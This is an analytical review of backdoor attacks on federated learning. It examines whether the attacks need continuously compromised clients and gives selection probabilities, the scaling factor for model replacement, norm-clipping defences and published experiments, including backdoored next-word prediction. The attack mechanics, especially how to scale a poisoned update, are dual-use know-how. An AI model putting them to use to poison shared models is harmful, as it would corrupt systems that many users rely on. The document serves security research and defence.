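# Backdoor attacks on federated learning that depend on continuously compromised clients, and why they struggle at scale

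## How federated learning works and what the attacker controls

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay with many separate owners. Each participating phone, computer or data centre, called a client, trains the model on its own data and sends a central server only the resulting change to the model, called an update. The server combines the updates into a new shared model and sends it out for more training. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced the method's name and standard algorithm. Google uses federated learning for the Gboard phone keyboard, among other products.

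Because the server never sees the training data, it cannot directly check that a client trained honestly. An attacker who takes over some clients can therefore plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that the shared model shows only when a particular feature (the trigger) appears in its input. In most published attacks, the compromised clients send poisoned updates over many rounds of training. It is unclear whether an attacker could keep this up in a system with millions of clients.

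### One round of training

*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) divides a training round into five steps. The server first selects some of the eligible clients; a phone might qualify only while it is idle, plugged in and on unmetered wi-fi. The selected clients download the current model and a training program. Each client then trains the model on its own data, typically with stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the model's weights (its numerical parameters) a little after each small batch of examples. Next, the server collects and combines the updates, and it may drop the slowest clients once enough have reported. Finally, it applies the combined update to the shared model, which becomes the starting point for the next round.

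The usual rule for combining is federated averaging, or FedAvg, which Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues (2025), in *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning*, still describe as the most used. Over the clients chosen in round $t$ it reads

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k \in S_t} \frac{n_k}{n_{S_t}}\, w_{t+1}^{k}, \qquad n_{S_t} = \sum_{k \in S_t} n_k .$$

Here $w_{t+1}$ is the new shared model, written as a list of weights, and $S_t$ is the set of chosen clients. Client $k$ holds $n_k$ training examples and ends its local training with weights $w_{t+1}^{k}$, while $n_{S_t}$ is the number of examples on all the chosen clients together. Since the fractions add up to one, the same rule in terms of updates is

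$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_{k \in S_t} \frac{n_k}{n_{S_t}}\, \Delta_k, \qquad \Delta_k = w_{t+1}^{k} - w_t .$$

A client's influence on a round is its update multiplied by its share of the chosen clients' data. If ten chosen clients hold 500 examples each, each counts for a tenth. If one of them holds 5,000, it counts for more than half. Many experiments avoid this by giving all clients equal weight, $1/m$ for $m$ chosen clients. Weighting by data size can also help an attacker. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) points out that a compromised client could lie about how much data it has.

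*How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) multiplies the sum of the $m$ updates by $\eta/n$, where $n$ is the total number of clients and $\eta$ is a learning rate that the server sets. Setting $\eta = n/m$ gives the plain average. The paper's image experiments use $n = 100$, $m = 10$ and $\eta = 1$, so each round moves the shared model only a tenth of the way towards the average of the local models.

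### Secure aggregation

An update can leak information about the data behind it. In a keyboard model, for instance, it may reveal which words someone typed. Secure aggregation addresses this with cryptography that lets the server learn only the sum of the updates. In the protocol from *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016), every pair of clients agrees on a random mask, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. If client A has the value 5, client B has 9, and their mask is 20, the server receives 25 and −11, which still sum to 14. (The real protocol works modulo a fixed number, so that each masked value looks random.) Because a client that drops out would leave its masks uncancelled, the clients distribute pieces of their secrets beforehand, and the server can rebuild the missing masks as long as enough clients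 remain. The protocol tolerates the loss of up to a third of them.

Secure aggregation protects privacy but doesn't make clients honest. Bonawitz and colleagues assume in their security analysis that every client follows the protocol. Bagdasaryan and colleagues argue that secure aggregation makes a backdoor attack easier, because the server can't notice an odd update or trace it to its sender. Defences that inspect individual updates need a server that can see them, so their results don't carry over directly to systems with secure aggregation.

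### Who the clients are and how their data differ

The term "federated learning" covers two rather different arrangements. Cross-device training uses phones or similar devices. Avent and colleagues give typical figures of one million to ten billion devices in the population, 50 to 5,000 chosen per round, and 500 to 10,000 rounds over one to ten days. A given device will probably take part at most once in training a given model. The server also has little control over which devices take part, because they come and go, so *A Field Guide to Federated Optimization* (2021) treats the sampling process as largely given.

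Cross-silo training joins organisations such as hospitals or banks. According to *Cross-Silo Federated Learning* (Huang, Huang and Liu, 2022), it usually involves no more than a hundred clients, and most of them take part in every round. Avent and colleagues conclude that an attacker with a single client may therefore have an enormous effect in cross-silo training, while the same attacker may be insignificant in cross-device training.

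Academic experiments usually fall between the two. The image experiments of Bagdasaryan and colleagues simulate 100 clients and choose ten at random each round. As in cross-device training, the server samples clients, but each client is chosen about once every ten rounds, more often than a real phone would be.

Clients also hold different data, because people type and photograph different things. Researchers call such data non-IID, meaning not independent and identically distributed across clients. Clients can differ in their inputs (handwriting with different slants), their mix of labels (kangaroos appear mostly in Australia), what a given label looks like, how people apply it, or how much data they hold. Most experiments vary only the mix of labels. They split a standard dataset unevenly among clients, usually with a Dirichlet distribution, which generates random sets of proportions that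 add up to one.

Hsu, Qi and Brown (2019), in *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification*, draw each client's class proportions $q$ from

$$q \sim \mathrm{Dir}(\alpha\, p),$$

where $p$ is the class mix of the whole population and $\alpha$ sets the evenness. As $\alpha$ grows very large, all clients get the same mix. As it approaches zero, each client holds a single class. Their clients all have 500 images, so only the mix varies and the amount does not.

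The same value of $\alpha$ can describe different data splits in different papers. *Rethinking LoRA for Data Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2026) gives every class the full parameter $\alpha$, whereas Hsu and colleagues divide it among the classes. With ten equally common classes, $\alpha = 0.5$ in the first convention is therefore equivalent to $\alpha = 5$ in the second. Under the first convention, each of the ten classes makes up 10% of a client's data on average, with a standard deviation of about 21 percentage points for $\alpha = 0.1$, 12 for $\alpha = 0.5$ and 3 for $\alpha = 10$.

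Uneven data across clients also make honest training harder. In one experiment by Hsu and colleagues, with five of 100 clients training per round, plain FedAvg's accuracy fell to around 35% as the data became more skewed, while a version with server momentum stayed above 75%. Making the data more uneven in an experiment therefore affects performance on the main task as well as the attack.

### The backdoor and the attacker

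Bagdasaryan and colleagues give two examples of backdoors. In the first, an image classifier labels cars with racing stripes as birds and handles other pictures normally. In the second, a keyboard model suggests a word the attacker chose after the user types a particular phrase, such as "delicious" after "pasta from Astoria is". Neither trigger requires anyone to tamper with the input when the model is in use, because the stripes are already on the car and the user types the phrase. Other backdoors respond to a small pattern of pixels, which the attacker has to add to each picture.

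An attacker can get such behaviour into an update in two ways. With data poisoning, the attacker changes only the client's training data, for instance by labelling striped cars as birds, and lets the normal training program run. With model poisoning, the attacker interferes with the training procedure or the update itself. The best-known form is model replacement, which multiplies the poisoned update so that it survives averaging. Because data poisoning also changes the update, Avent and colleagues treat it as a special case of model poisoning. They conjecture that model poisoning is provably stronger, though they knew of no formal result. Data poisoning may be possible on many more clients, since the attacker needs to influence only what a device records, not the software that trains on it. Nguyen and colleagues found that attackers in the literature rarely rely on data poisoning alone,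 because averaging cancels most of its effect.

The threat model of Bagdasaryan and colleagues has become a common reference point. Their attacker has full control of one or several clients, such as phones with malware in the learning software. On those clients the attacker

- chooses the training data,
- sets the training procedure, including the number of passes and the learning rate,
- can rewrite the resulting weights before sending them, and
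- can change any of this from one round to the next.

The attacker cannot control how the server combines updates or when it selects each client. The attacker also cannot control the honest clients, which train correctly on their own data. The server sends the shared model to every client it selects, so the attacker can see it, but in cross-device training the attacker's copy may be some rounds out of date.

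The attacker wants a model that stays accurate on its main task and keeps the backdoor for several rounds after the attack. But Bagdasaryan and colleagues count an attack as successful even if it sometimes fails, and even if backdoor accuracy is high in only a single round. They argue that a security hole is dangerous even when nobody can exploit it reliably. This argument is reasonable for a system that keeps training a model while people use it. It is less convincing for the process that Avent and colleagues describe, in which intermediate models make no live predictions and the finished model goes through quality checks and a staged release. In that process, a backdoor that fades before training ends does not harm users.

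### Three meanings of "continuous"

People who call these attacks continuous may mean that the attacker keeps control of the devices over a long period, that the server repeatedly chooses compromised clients, or that compromised clients send poisoned updates in many rounds.

Continuous control of a client and continuous participation in training can easily occur separately in a large system. Malware can sit on a phone for a year without the server ever choosing that phone. If the server does choose it, the attacker can send honest updates and wait for a better moment. An attacker with many phones can also get poisoned updates into round after round even though no single phone takes part twice. Avent and colleagues allow for this case, noting that one adversary with several colluding clients could achieve continuous participation. An attack that needs only one poisoned update may still require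 long control of a device, because the attacker has to wait for the server to choose it.

Nguyen and colleagues' survey uses "continuous" loosely in the third sense, to describe any attack that runs in all rounds or in a portion of them. By that standard, 12 of the 16 attacks they compare are continuous. One of the 12 is *Neurotoxin* (2022), which describes its attack as "few-shot" because the attacker takes part in only a limited number of rounds.

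### Attack schedules and measures

Experimenters have to decide when the poisoned updates arrive. Four schedules cover most of the literature.

| Schedule | Rounds with poisoned updates | What the experimenter assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Single-shot | One | A compromised client is chosen once |
| Fixed-frequency | Every *f*-th round, by design | A compromised client is always there on time |
| Random-sampling | Those in which the server happens to choose a compromised client | A certain share of all clients is compromised |
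| Attack window | A set number, after which the attacker stops | A compromised client is there in each of those rounds |

*Attack of the Tails* (2020) tests defences against one attack every ten rounds. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019) tests both fixed-frequency and random-sampling attacks. *Neurotoxin* uses a window of at least 40 rounds, the fewest in which its baseline attack reached 100% accuracy on all the triggers. It also calls this a fixed-frequency attack, though here the term means that the attacker has exactly one device in every round of the window.

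Random sampling is the only schedule in which the server chooses clients by chance. Tests with the other schedules show what poisoned updates do once they reach the server, but not how often an attacker could get them there.

The main measure is the attack success rate, which some papers call backdoor accuracy. For a set $\tilde{D}$ of test inputs that contain the trigger, a model $f$ and the attacker's chosen output $\tau$, it is

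$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{|\tilde{D}|} \sum_{x \in \tilde{D}} \mathbf{1}[f(x) = \tau],$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Main-task accuracy is the share of ordinary test inputs that the model gets right:

$$\mathrm{MTA} = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(x,y) \in D} \mathbf{1}[f(x) = y].$$

An attacker wants both to be high. The success rate can be above zero even when an attack fails. When Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested a pixel pattern meant to make the model label every image as a bird, a failed attack still scored 10% because a tenth of the test images were birds. It also matters whether a paper reports the rate at one moment or averages it over rounds, as that paper does for repeated attacks. An average of 50% could mean that the backdoor works on half of the inputs in every round, or that it works on all of them in half of the rounds and none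 in the rest.

Lifespan measures a backdoor's durability as the number of rounds its success rate stays above a threshold $\gamma$ after the attack stops. *Chameleon* (2023), which presents a method for making backdoors last, writes it as $L(\gamma)$ and reports it for thresholds of 50% and 60%. Lifespans at different thresholds aren't comparable, and converting a lifespan to calendar time requires knowing how quickly the system completes rounds.

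### The claim

Li, Wu and Wang (2024), in *Foundation Models in Federated Learning*, make the most direct case against the established attacks. They present a rival attack that poisons synthetic data the server uses in training, so it needs no compromised clients. By contrast, they write, "classic attacks require continuous client compromise to sustain malicious updates throughout FL training" (FL is federated learning). They add that such attacks have trouble taking over enough clients in settings with millions of users, and that very uneven data "can hinder their effectiveness". Their supporting experiments simulate at most 100 clients in the "cross-device" setting.

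Li and colleagues use "classic attacks" to mean those that start from the client side, including model poisoning. The first part of their claim, that such attacks *require* continuous compromise, is therefore very strong. A single-shot attack whose backdoor survived until the model's release would refute it as worded. A weaker version, that most of these attacks fade once the poisoned updates stop, could still be true.

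It is unclear whether the claim about numbers means that the attacker needs a certain count of clients or a certain share of them. Ten compromised clients are a tenth of a simulated population of 100 but a millionth of a real one of ten million. The claim about imbalance is only that it can hinder the attacker, so one example would be enough to support it. It is harder to establish how often uneven data hinder the attacker and which kind of unevenness does so. Li and colleagues vary the data with a Dirichlet split, the method experimenters most often use to make the mix of classes uneven.

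## How often a compromised client is chosen, and how much averaging dilutes it

Simple arithmetic can test part of the claim that large populations hinder these attacks, given how often the server picks a compromised client and how far that client's update then moves the shared model. Population size affects how often a compromised client is picked, but has little direct effect on how far one update moves the model. That depends mainly on how many clients train in each round and whether the attacker scales up the update.

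### How often the server picks a compromised client

Suppose a system has $n$ clients and an attacker controls $a$ of them, a share of $e = a/n$. In each round the server picks $m$ different clients at random. The number of compromised clients among them, $J$, follows a hypergeometric distribution, which also gives the number of aces in a hand of cards:

$$P(J=j) = \frac{\binom{a}{j}\binom{n-a}{m-j}}{\binom{n}{m}}.$$

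The average of $J$ is $em$. The chance that a round contains at least one compromised client is

$$P(J \ge 1) = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-a}{m}}{\binom{n}{m}} \approx 1-(1-e)^m .$$

The approximation treats every pick as a separate draw from the whole population. Maric and Abbas (2026) use it in *Temporal Exposure to Byzantine Vulnerability Under Intermittent Participation in Federated Learning* when the population is large and each round selects relatively few clients. It is slightly inaccurate for the small populations in many simulations. *Protecting Federated Learning from Extreme Model Poisoning Attacks* (2023) gives an example in which five of 100 clients are malicious and 20 train per round. At least one malicious client is selected in 68% of rounds according to the exact formula, and in 64% according to the approximation.

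For phones the numbers are much larger. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* suggests ten million clients or more as realistic, with 100 to 1,000 of them chosen per round. *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (2019), which describes Google's production system, reported about ten million daily active devices across several applications. An example at this scale has $n$ = 10 million, $m$ = 1,000 and 1,000 compromised devices, a share of 0.01%. This is roughly the largest share that *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) considers practical for an attacker who tampers with updates directly.

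An average round then contains 0.1 compromised clients. About 9.5% of rounds contain at least one, and only 0.5% contain more than one. When compromised clients are this rare, the wait for the next one roughly follows a geometric distribution, as *Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning by Rare Embeddings and Gradient Ensembling* (2022) points out. The number of coin tosses needed to get a head follows the same kind of distribution. The average wait is 10.5 rounds, but about one wait in twenty is longer than 30 rounds.

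Fixed-frequency experiments remove this variation. To compare the two schedules fairly, *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* places one attacker in every $f$-th round with $f = 1/(em)$, which would be every tenth round in the example above. This keeps the average number of attackers the same as under random sampling but spaces them evenly. In one of the paper's settings, 3.3% of clients are malicious and 30 train per round, so $f = 1$ and the fixed schedule has an attacker in every round, while random sampling would leave about 36% of rounds with none.

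An attacker can fairly easily get a compromised client selected at least once. If rounds are independent and each has a chance $P$ of including a compromised client, the chance that at least one of $W$ rounds includes one is $1-(1-P)^W$. For the attacker with 1,000 devices, this chance passes 99% within 50 rounds. Even an attacker with one device among ten million has a 63% chance of taking part at least once in 10,000 rounds, but only 5% in 500 rounds.

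Being chosen consistently is much harder than being chosen once. The attacker with 1,000 devices has less than one chance in ten billion of being present in ten given rounds in a row. To be present in 99% of rounds, an attacker needs $em$ to be about 4.6. That takes about 46,000 of the ten million devices with 1,000 clients per round, and about 450,000 with 100 clients per round. Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues (2021), in *RoFL*, similarly expect that the server will probably choose an attacker at least once, but that consistent participation would take more than 1% of clients, or hundreds of thousands of devices in a large deployment. Their 1% is a reasonable order of magnitude, but the true figure depends heavily on the number of clients per round.

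None of this applies to cross-silo systems in which every client trains in every round ($m = n$), because a compromised organisation is then always present.

Papers usually report attacker strength as a percentage of clients, so the number of compromised clients depends on the population. The image simulation of Bagdasaryan and colleagues has 100 clients, so 1% is one client. Their word-prediction simulation has 83,293 clients, each a Reddit user, so 1% is about 833. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* uses handwritten digits from 3,383 people, so 1% is about 34.

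| Clients in total | Clients per round | 1% of clients | Average compromised per round | Rounds with at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 1 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 3,383 | 30 | 34 | 0.3 | 26% |
| 83,293 | 100 | 833 | 1 | 63% |
| 10 million | 1,000 | 100,000 | 10 | over 99.9% |

An attacker with 1% of a real phone population would be present almost all the time, but would need 100,000 phones.

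All these figures assume that the server is equally likely to pick any client. In practice a phone has to be eligible, and compromised phones may be eligible more or less often than others. If compromised clients take part with probability $p_B$ and honest ones with probability $p_H$, Maric and Abbas give the expected compromised share among participants as

$$e_{\text{active}} = \frac{a\,p_B}{a\,p_B + (n-a)\,p_H}.$$

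If the 1,000 compromised devices were ten times as likely to take part as honest ones, their share of participants would rise from 0.01% to about 0.1%. Rounds would contain one of them on average, and 63% of rounds would contain at least one. Participation also depends on the time of day. *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* reports that the number of participating devices varied fourfold over 24 hours in a mostly American population. Compromised devices in another time zone would therefore appear in clusters, so the formula for independent rounds is only a rough approximation.

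### What averaging does to a poisoned update

Now suppose the server has picked one compromised client. If the server takes an unweighted average of $m$ updates, the model changes by

$$w_{t+1}-w_t = \frac{1}{m}\,\Delta_{\text{attacker}} + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{\text{honest } i} \Delta_i .$$

When $m$ clients train, the poisoned update counts for $1/m$ of the average, or a thousandth if $m$ is 1,000. Bagdasaryan and colleagues write that the shared model soon forgets a backdoor planted this way. They add that the server would have to choose the attacker often, and that even then the poisoning would be very slow. They report that data poisoning, their baseline attack, gets much weaker as $m$ grows.

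Sampling more clients per round selects compromised clients more often but dilutes each client's update, and the two effects offset each other. If $J$ of the $m$ clients in a round are compromised and all send the same update, its weight in the average is $J/m$. Since $J$ averages $em$, where $e$ is the compromised share of the population, the weight of an unscaled update averages $e$ over many rounds, whatever the value of $m$.

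A small simulation can match how often an attacker takes part in a large system but still give an unscaled poisoned update far too much weight. If one of 100 clients is compromised and ten are chosen per round, the compromised client takes part in a tenth of rounds. If 1,000 of ten million devices are compromised and 1,000 are chosen per round, at least one compromised device takes part in about a tenth of rounds. But the poisoned update has a weight of 1/10 in the simulation and 1/1,000 in the large system, a hundredfold difference.

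The honest part of the average also shrinks as rounds get larger, but more slowly than the attacker's part. *On Large-Cohort Training for Federated Learning* (2021) measured the angles between client updates under FedAvg and found them to be almost right angles on average. The length of an average of $m$ such updates is proportional to $1/\sqrt{m}$. If all updates have the same length, the honest part is about $\sqrt{m}$ times as long as one attacker's unscaled contribution, or about three times as long for $m = 10$ and 32 times for $m = 1,000$. Even a small poisoned contribution could survive, however, if honest updates hardly change the weights that encode the backdoor.

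### The scaling factor in model replacement

An attacker who tampers with updates can undo the dilution by multiplying the poisoned update before sending it. Bagdasaryan and colleagues derive the necessary factor from their averaging rule,

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Delta_i ,$$

where $\eta$ is the server's learning rate. Let client $m$ be the attacker's, and suppose that the attacker has trained a backdoored model $x$ and wants it to become the next shared model. Setting $w_{t+1} = x$ and solving for the attacker's update gives

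$$\Delta_m = \frac{n}{\eta}\,(x-w_t) - \sum_{i=1}^{m-1}\Delta_i .$$

The attacker doesn't know the honest updates in the sum on the right. Bagdasaryan and colleagues assume that they roughly cancel, which leaves

$$\Delta_m \approx \frac{n}{\eta}\,(x-w_t).$$

So the attacker takes the difference between the backdoored model and the current one and multiplies it by $n/\eta$.

The assumption that honest updates cancel is most plausible late in training. Early on, the model is learning patterns that all clients share, such as frequent words and common shapes, so their updates point in similar directions and add up to a large change. Once the model has learned these patterns, each update mostly reflects what is peculiar to one client's data, and the updates largely cancel, though never completely, given the $1/\sqrt{m}$ rule. The remainder is about the same change that the honest clients would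 have made to the model anyway. It moves the result slightly away from $x$ but doesn't prevent the replacement, and its relative size falls as $m$ grows.

The $n$ in the factor makes it look as if a larger population requires more scaling. But whoever runs the server has to raise $\eta$ along with $n$, because otherwise honest training would barely move the model either. With $\eta = n/m$ the server takes the plain average, and the factor becomes

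$$\frac{n}{\eta} = m .$$

In the ten-million-device example, the attacker would have to multiply the update by 1,000. The factor would be the same in a population of ten thousand or a billion, as long as 1,000 clients trained in each round.

The settings in published experiments fit this, with one exception. The word-prediction experiment of Bagdasaryan and colleagues has 83,293 clients, 100 per round, and $\eta = 800$, so the factor is about 100, close to $m$. Lycklama and colleagues use a factor of 30 in a digit-recognition experiment with 3,383 clients and 30 per round. The exception is the image experiment of Bagdasaryan and colleagues, where the factor is 100 although only ten clients train per round. The server there moves the model only a tenth of the way to the average, so the attacker has to make up for that as well.

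More generally, under plain averaging a factor of $s$ moves the model about $s/m$ of the way from $w_t$ to $x$. With $s = 1$ this is the dilution described above, and with $s = m$ it is full replacement. If the server picks several of the attacker's clients in one round, they can divide the scaled update among themselves. (If the server weights clients by data size, the factor is instead the inverse of the attacker's share of the round's data.)

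In model replacement, the attacker scales up its update so that it survives averaging. Bagdasaryan and colleagues confirmed in simulations that a compromised client may then need to be selected only once if the server has no defence, whereas an unscaled attack needs repeated selection. This makes the difficulty of staying present in a large population matter much less.

### How norm clipping limits scaling

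A scaled update is very large, so an obvious defence is to limit the size of updates. The usual measure of size is the norm $\lVert\Delta\rVert$, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the weights. Norm clipping with a bound $M$ replaces each update by

$$\Delta' = \Delta \cdot \min\!\left(1, \frac{M}{\lVert\Delta\rVert}\right).$$

Updates of length at most $M$ stay unchanged, and longer ones shrink to length $M$ but keep their direction. One compromised client can then move an unweighted average by at most $M/m$, however much the attacker scales up its update.

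*Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* uses 30 clients per round and tests bounds of 3, 5 and 10 on the norm of each client's update. Averaging divides each update by 30, so one attacker can move the model by at most 0.1, 0.17 or 0.33 in a round. The bounds have little effect on honest clients, since in most rounds 90% of their updates have a norm below 2. To replace the model in one round under a bound of 3, the attacker has to find a backdoored model within 0.1 of the current one.

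With 1,000 clients per round and the same bound, one attacker moves the model by at most 0.003 per appearance. Moving it 0.1 would then take at least 34 appearances, even if every poisoned update pointed the same way and honest training undid nothing in between. At 0.1 appearances per round, that is about 340 rounds. The claim about continuous compromise is most plausible here, because clipping can turn an attack that needs one appearance into one that needs many. Over $R$ rounds, the attacker can move the model by a total of $R \cdot em \cdot M/m = ReM$ on average. The number of clients per round, $m$, cancels again, leaving the compromised share, $e$.

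The bound $M$ limits only how far the model moves, and a short move in the right direction may be enough for some backdoors. Lycklama and colleagues found that clipping blocked some backdoors but not others when an attacker took part in every round. Choosing $M$ is also difficult because honest updates usually shrink as the model converges, so a fixed bound lets an attacker send larger updates relative to honest ones late in training. Lycklama and colleagues therefore set the bound at 1.5 times the median size of the current updates. In their digit experiment this gave bounds between 0.24 and 0.86, so with 30 clients per round one attacker could move the model by at most 0.008 to 0.029.

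Under secure aggregation, the server can't clip individual updates, and it can't trust malicious clients to clip their own. *RoFL* addresses this with zero-knowledge proofs, which let a client prove that its update is within the bound without revealing the update.

### What happens between appearances

If an attacker's clients are chosen only occasionally, the backdoor can also fade between those rounds as honest clients keep training the model. *Neurotoxin* explains this with a simplified case in which the backdoor depends on one weight of the model. Each round of honest training might change that weight and erase the backdoor, so the chance that it is still there falls with each round.

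To see how this interacts with gaps between attacks, suppose that a backdoor loses half its strength every 20 rounds. This is only an illustration, and the half-life is an invented number. In the one-weight picture it corresponds to a 3.4% chance of erasure per round. After a gap of $g$ rounds, the remaining strength is

$$s(g) = 2^{-g/20}.$$

About 71% of the backdoor remains after 10 rounds, and 3% after 100. The attacker with 1,000 devices among ten million typically waits about 10 rounds between poisoned updates. An attacker with 100 devices would wait about 100 rounds on average, so the backdoor would be nearly gone before the next poisoned update arrived.

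The same model shows why unscaled attacks in particular depend on frequent participation. If the effects of successive updates add up, an attacker present in every round eventually builds up about 29 times the effect of one update. With one attack every ten rounds, this falls to 3.4 times, and with one every hundred rounds, to 1.03 times, which is almost no build-up. An attacker who can replace the global model in one round doesn't need build-up and only has to worry about the backdoor fading.

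Half-lives vary among real backdoors. *On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning* (Lachnit and Karame, 2025) shows that how long a backdoor lasts depends strongly on the honest clients' training settings, which the server chooses. These include the learning rate, batch size and number of passes over the data. With a half-life of 200 rounds instead of 20, 71% of the backdoor would remain after a gap of 100 rounds, and the attacker with 100 devices would be in a much better position.

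### Three meanings of "scale"

Attacking "at scale" could mean facing a larger population with the same number of compromised clients, a larger population with the same share of compromised clients, or more clients in each round. The table starts from the example above and changes one thing at a time. Its last column gives the average weight of unscaled poisoned updates over many rounds.

| System | Compromised devices | Average per round | Rounds with at least one | Factor for full replacement | Average poisoned weight |
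|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million clients, 1,000 per round | 1,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% | 1,000 | 0.01% |
| 100 million clients, same number compromised | 1,000 | 0.01 | 1% | 1,000 | 0.001% |
| 100 million clients, same share compromised | 10,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% | 1,000 | 0.01% |
| 10 million clients, 5,000 per round | 1,000 | 0.5 | 39% | 5,000 | 0.01% |

If the population grows while the round size and the number of compromised devices stay the same, the server selects compromised devices less often. When it does select one, the poisoned update has the same effect as before. This case best fits the claim that these attacks struggle at scale, and it is probably the most common, because operators don't need larger rounds for larger populations. *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* found that a few hundred devices per round were enough for most models.

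If the compromised share stays the same, a larger population doesn't change a round, but the attacker must take over more devices, which presumably costs more. As an extreme example, Shejwalkar and colleagues note that some published attacks assume 25% of clients are compromised, which for an app with a billion installations would mean 250 million Android devices.

Sampling more clients per round, $m$, makes it more likely that a compromised client is chosen but gives each update less weight. The scaling factor needed to replace the model fully rises with $m$, and under clipping, the most that one compromised client can change the model in a round falls. The compromised share also varies less from round to round. Maric and Abbas put its variance at about $e(1-e)/m$, where $e$ is the compromised share of all clients, so small rounds are more likely to have an unusually high share of attackers.

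Whether larger rounds help the attacker depends on the aggregation rule. Shejwalkar and colleagues tested this for untargeted attacks, which try to lower the model's general accuracy. In most cases, the number of clients per round made no noticeable difference because the expected share of compromised clients stayed the same. The exception was model poisoning under plain averaging, where a single huge update can ruin the model. Larger rounds made this attack stronger because they were more likely to include a compromised client. The same should apply to an unclipped model-replacement attack, whose main obstacle is also getting a compromised client selected.

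## Experiments that planted a backdoor through compromised clients

Between 2018 and 2020, four research groups simulated federated learning with a few compromised clients and planted backdoors in the shared model. Their results broadly match the arithmetic above, in which a scaled update can take over the model in one round but unscaled updates have to be repeated. But in most of these experiments, the researchers decided in advance when the compromised clients would take part.

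### Model replacement in a single round

Bagdasaryan and colleagues ran one simulation with images and one with text. The image task used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. They divided its 50,000 training images unevenly among 100 clients, ten of which trained in each round. The attacker wanted the model to label certain cars as birds. The trigger was a feature that a few photographs already had: green paint (30 images), racing stripes (21) or a vertically striped wall behind the car (12).

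Only the attacker held training images with the trigger, so honest clients could not train the model to label them correctly. The test was also rather narrow, because the researchers made its 1,000 inputs by rotating and cropping three held-out trigger images. A backdoor accuracy of 100% therefore means that the model mislabelled every variant of those three images.

In the text task, the 83,293 Reddit users had written an average of 247 posts each. One backdoor made the model suggest "Jeep" after "like driving".

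In the baseline attack, data poisoning without scaling, a single update failed to plant the backdoor.

Model replacement worked much better. The attacker sent one poisoned update, scaled up by 100, and honest clients then trained for another 95 rounds. Backdoor accuracy immediately rose to almost 100% and then gradually declined, while main-task accuracy did not suffer. Scaling factors somewhat below 100 also gave high backdoor accuracy. In another test on the Reddit task, one update planted ten backdoors at once, each with an accuracy of at least 90%.

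The accuracy of the image backdoors dropped soon after the attack and then rose again, although nobody sent any more poisoned updates. Bagdasaryan and colleagues suggest that it dropped because the attacker trained with a low learning rate, so the backdoored model was very close to the current shared model. Most other nearby models lack the backdoor, and the larger steps of honest clients soon moved the shared model to one of those. They think accuracy rose again because the attack had also pushed the model in the general direction of the backdoor, and further training often led back there.

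The word-prediction backdoors showed no such drop. In that model, 94% of the weights represent individual words, and a client changes only those for words in its own data. If few people use the words in the trigger, honest clients rarely change the weights the backdoor relies on.

The attacker needed 20,000 ordinary images to train a usable backdoored model with a pixel-pattern trigger, compared with 640 for the car backdoors. Those 20,000 images are 40% of the CIFAR-10 training set, far more than one of 100 clients would normally hold.

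### Repeated attacks on a random schedule

Bagdasaryan and colleagues also gave the attacker a fixed share of clients, which sent poisoned updates whenever the server chose them. They averaged backdoor accuracy over 100 rounds. On CIFAR-10, model replacement with 1% of clients did as well as data poisoning with 20%. On Reddit, model replacement with 0.01% of clients reached a mean backdoor accuracy of 50%, while data poisoning needed 2.5% of clients for a similar effect.

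The paper gives two figures for how many compromised clients data poisoning needed on Reddit. Its introduction gives 400, compared with eight for model replacement, but its results give 2.5% of clients, which would be about 2,080. Model replacement therefore needed either a fiftieth or about a 250th as many clients. The table shows both figures, and its last column follows from the random selection of clients.

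| Task | Attack | Compromised clients | Share of all clients | Rounds with at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Model replacement | 1 | 1% | 10% |
| CIFAR-10 | Data poisoning | 20 | 20% | 90% |
| Reddit | Model replacement | 8 | 0.01% | 1% |
| Reddit | Data poisoning (results) | about 2,080 | 2.5% | 92% |
| Reddit | Data poisoning (introduction) | 400 | 0.5% | 38% |

If the percentages in the results are right, data poisoning had to be present in about nine out of ten rounds to match an attack present in one out of ten or one out of a hundred. This is good evidence that unscaled attacks with ordinary triggers depend on near-continuous participation. With 400 clients, the evidence would be weaker because the attacker would have been absent from most rounds.

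The 50% figure for eight Reddit clients is hard to reconcile with random selection. The server would choose one of the eight about once during the 100-round experiment, and in about 38% of runs it would never choose any of them. Even if the backdoor worked perfectly from the first poisoned update until the end of the run, the expected mean accuracy would be only about 36%, assuming the run began with a clean model. A single run in which the server first chose a compromised client about halfway through would give 50%, so luck could explain the result. Either way, the figure is probably an average of many rounds with no backdoor and many with a strong one, and an attacker with eight clients shouldn't count on it.

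### Which backdoors lasted

Some single-round backdoors lasted much longer than others. On CIFAR-10, the striped-wall backdoor outlasted the green-car one. Bagdasaryan and colleagues suspect that green cars look more like the honest clients' images, so honest training overwrites that backdoor sooner. They also note that if honest clients hold images similar to the trigger, the attack still succeeds but the backdoor fades faster.

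In the Reddit experiments, backdoors faded faster if they had a common trigger phrase or an unusual final word. "Like driving Jeep" had both, yet it stayed effective for more than 20 rounds. A backdoor with an unusual trigger phrase and a common final word lasted longer. The paper again suggests that this is because honest clients rarely train on unusual phrases, but it doesn't test this directly.

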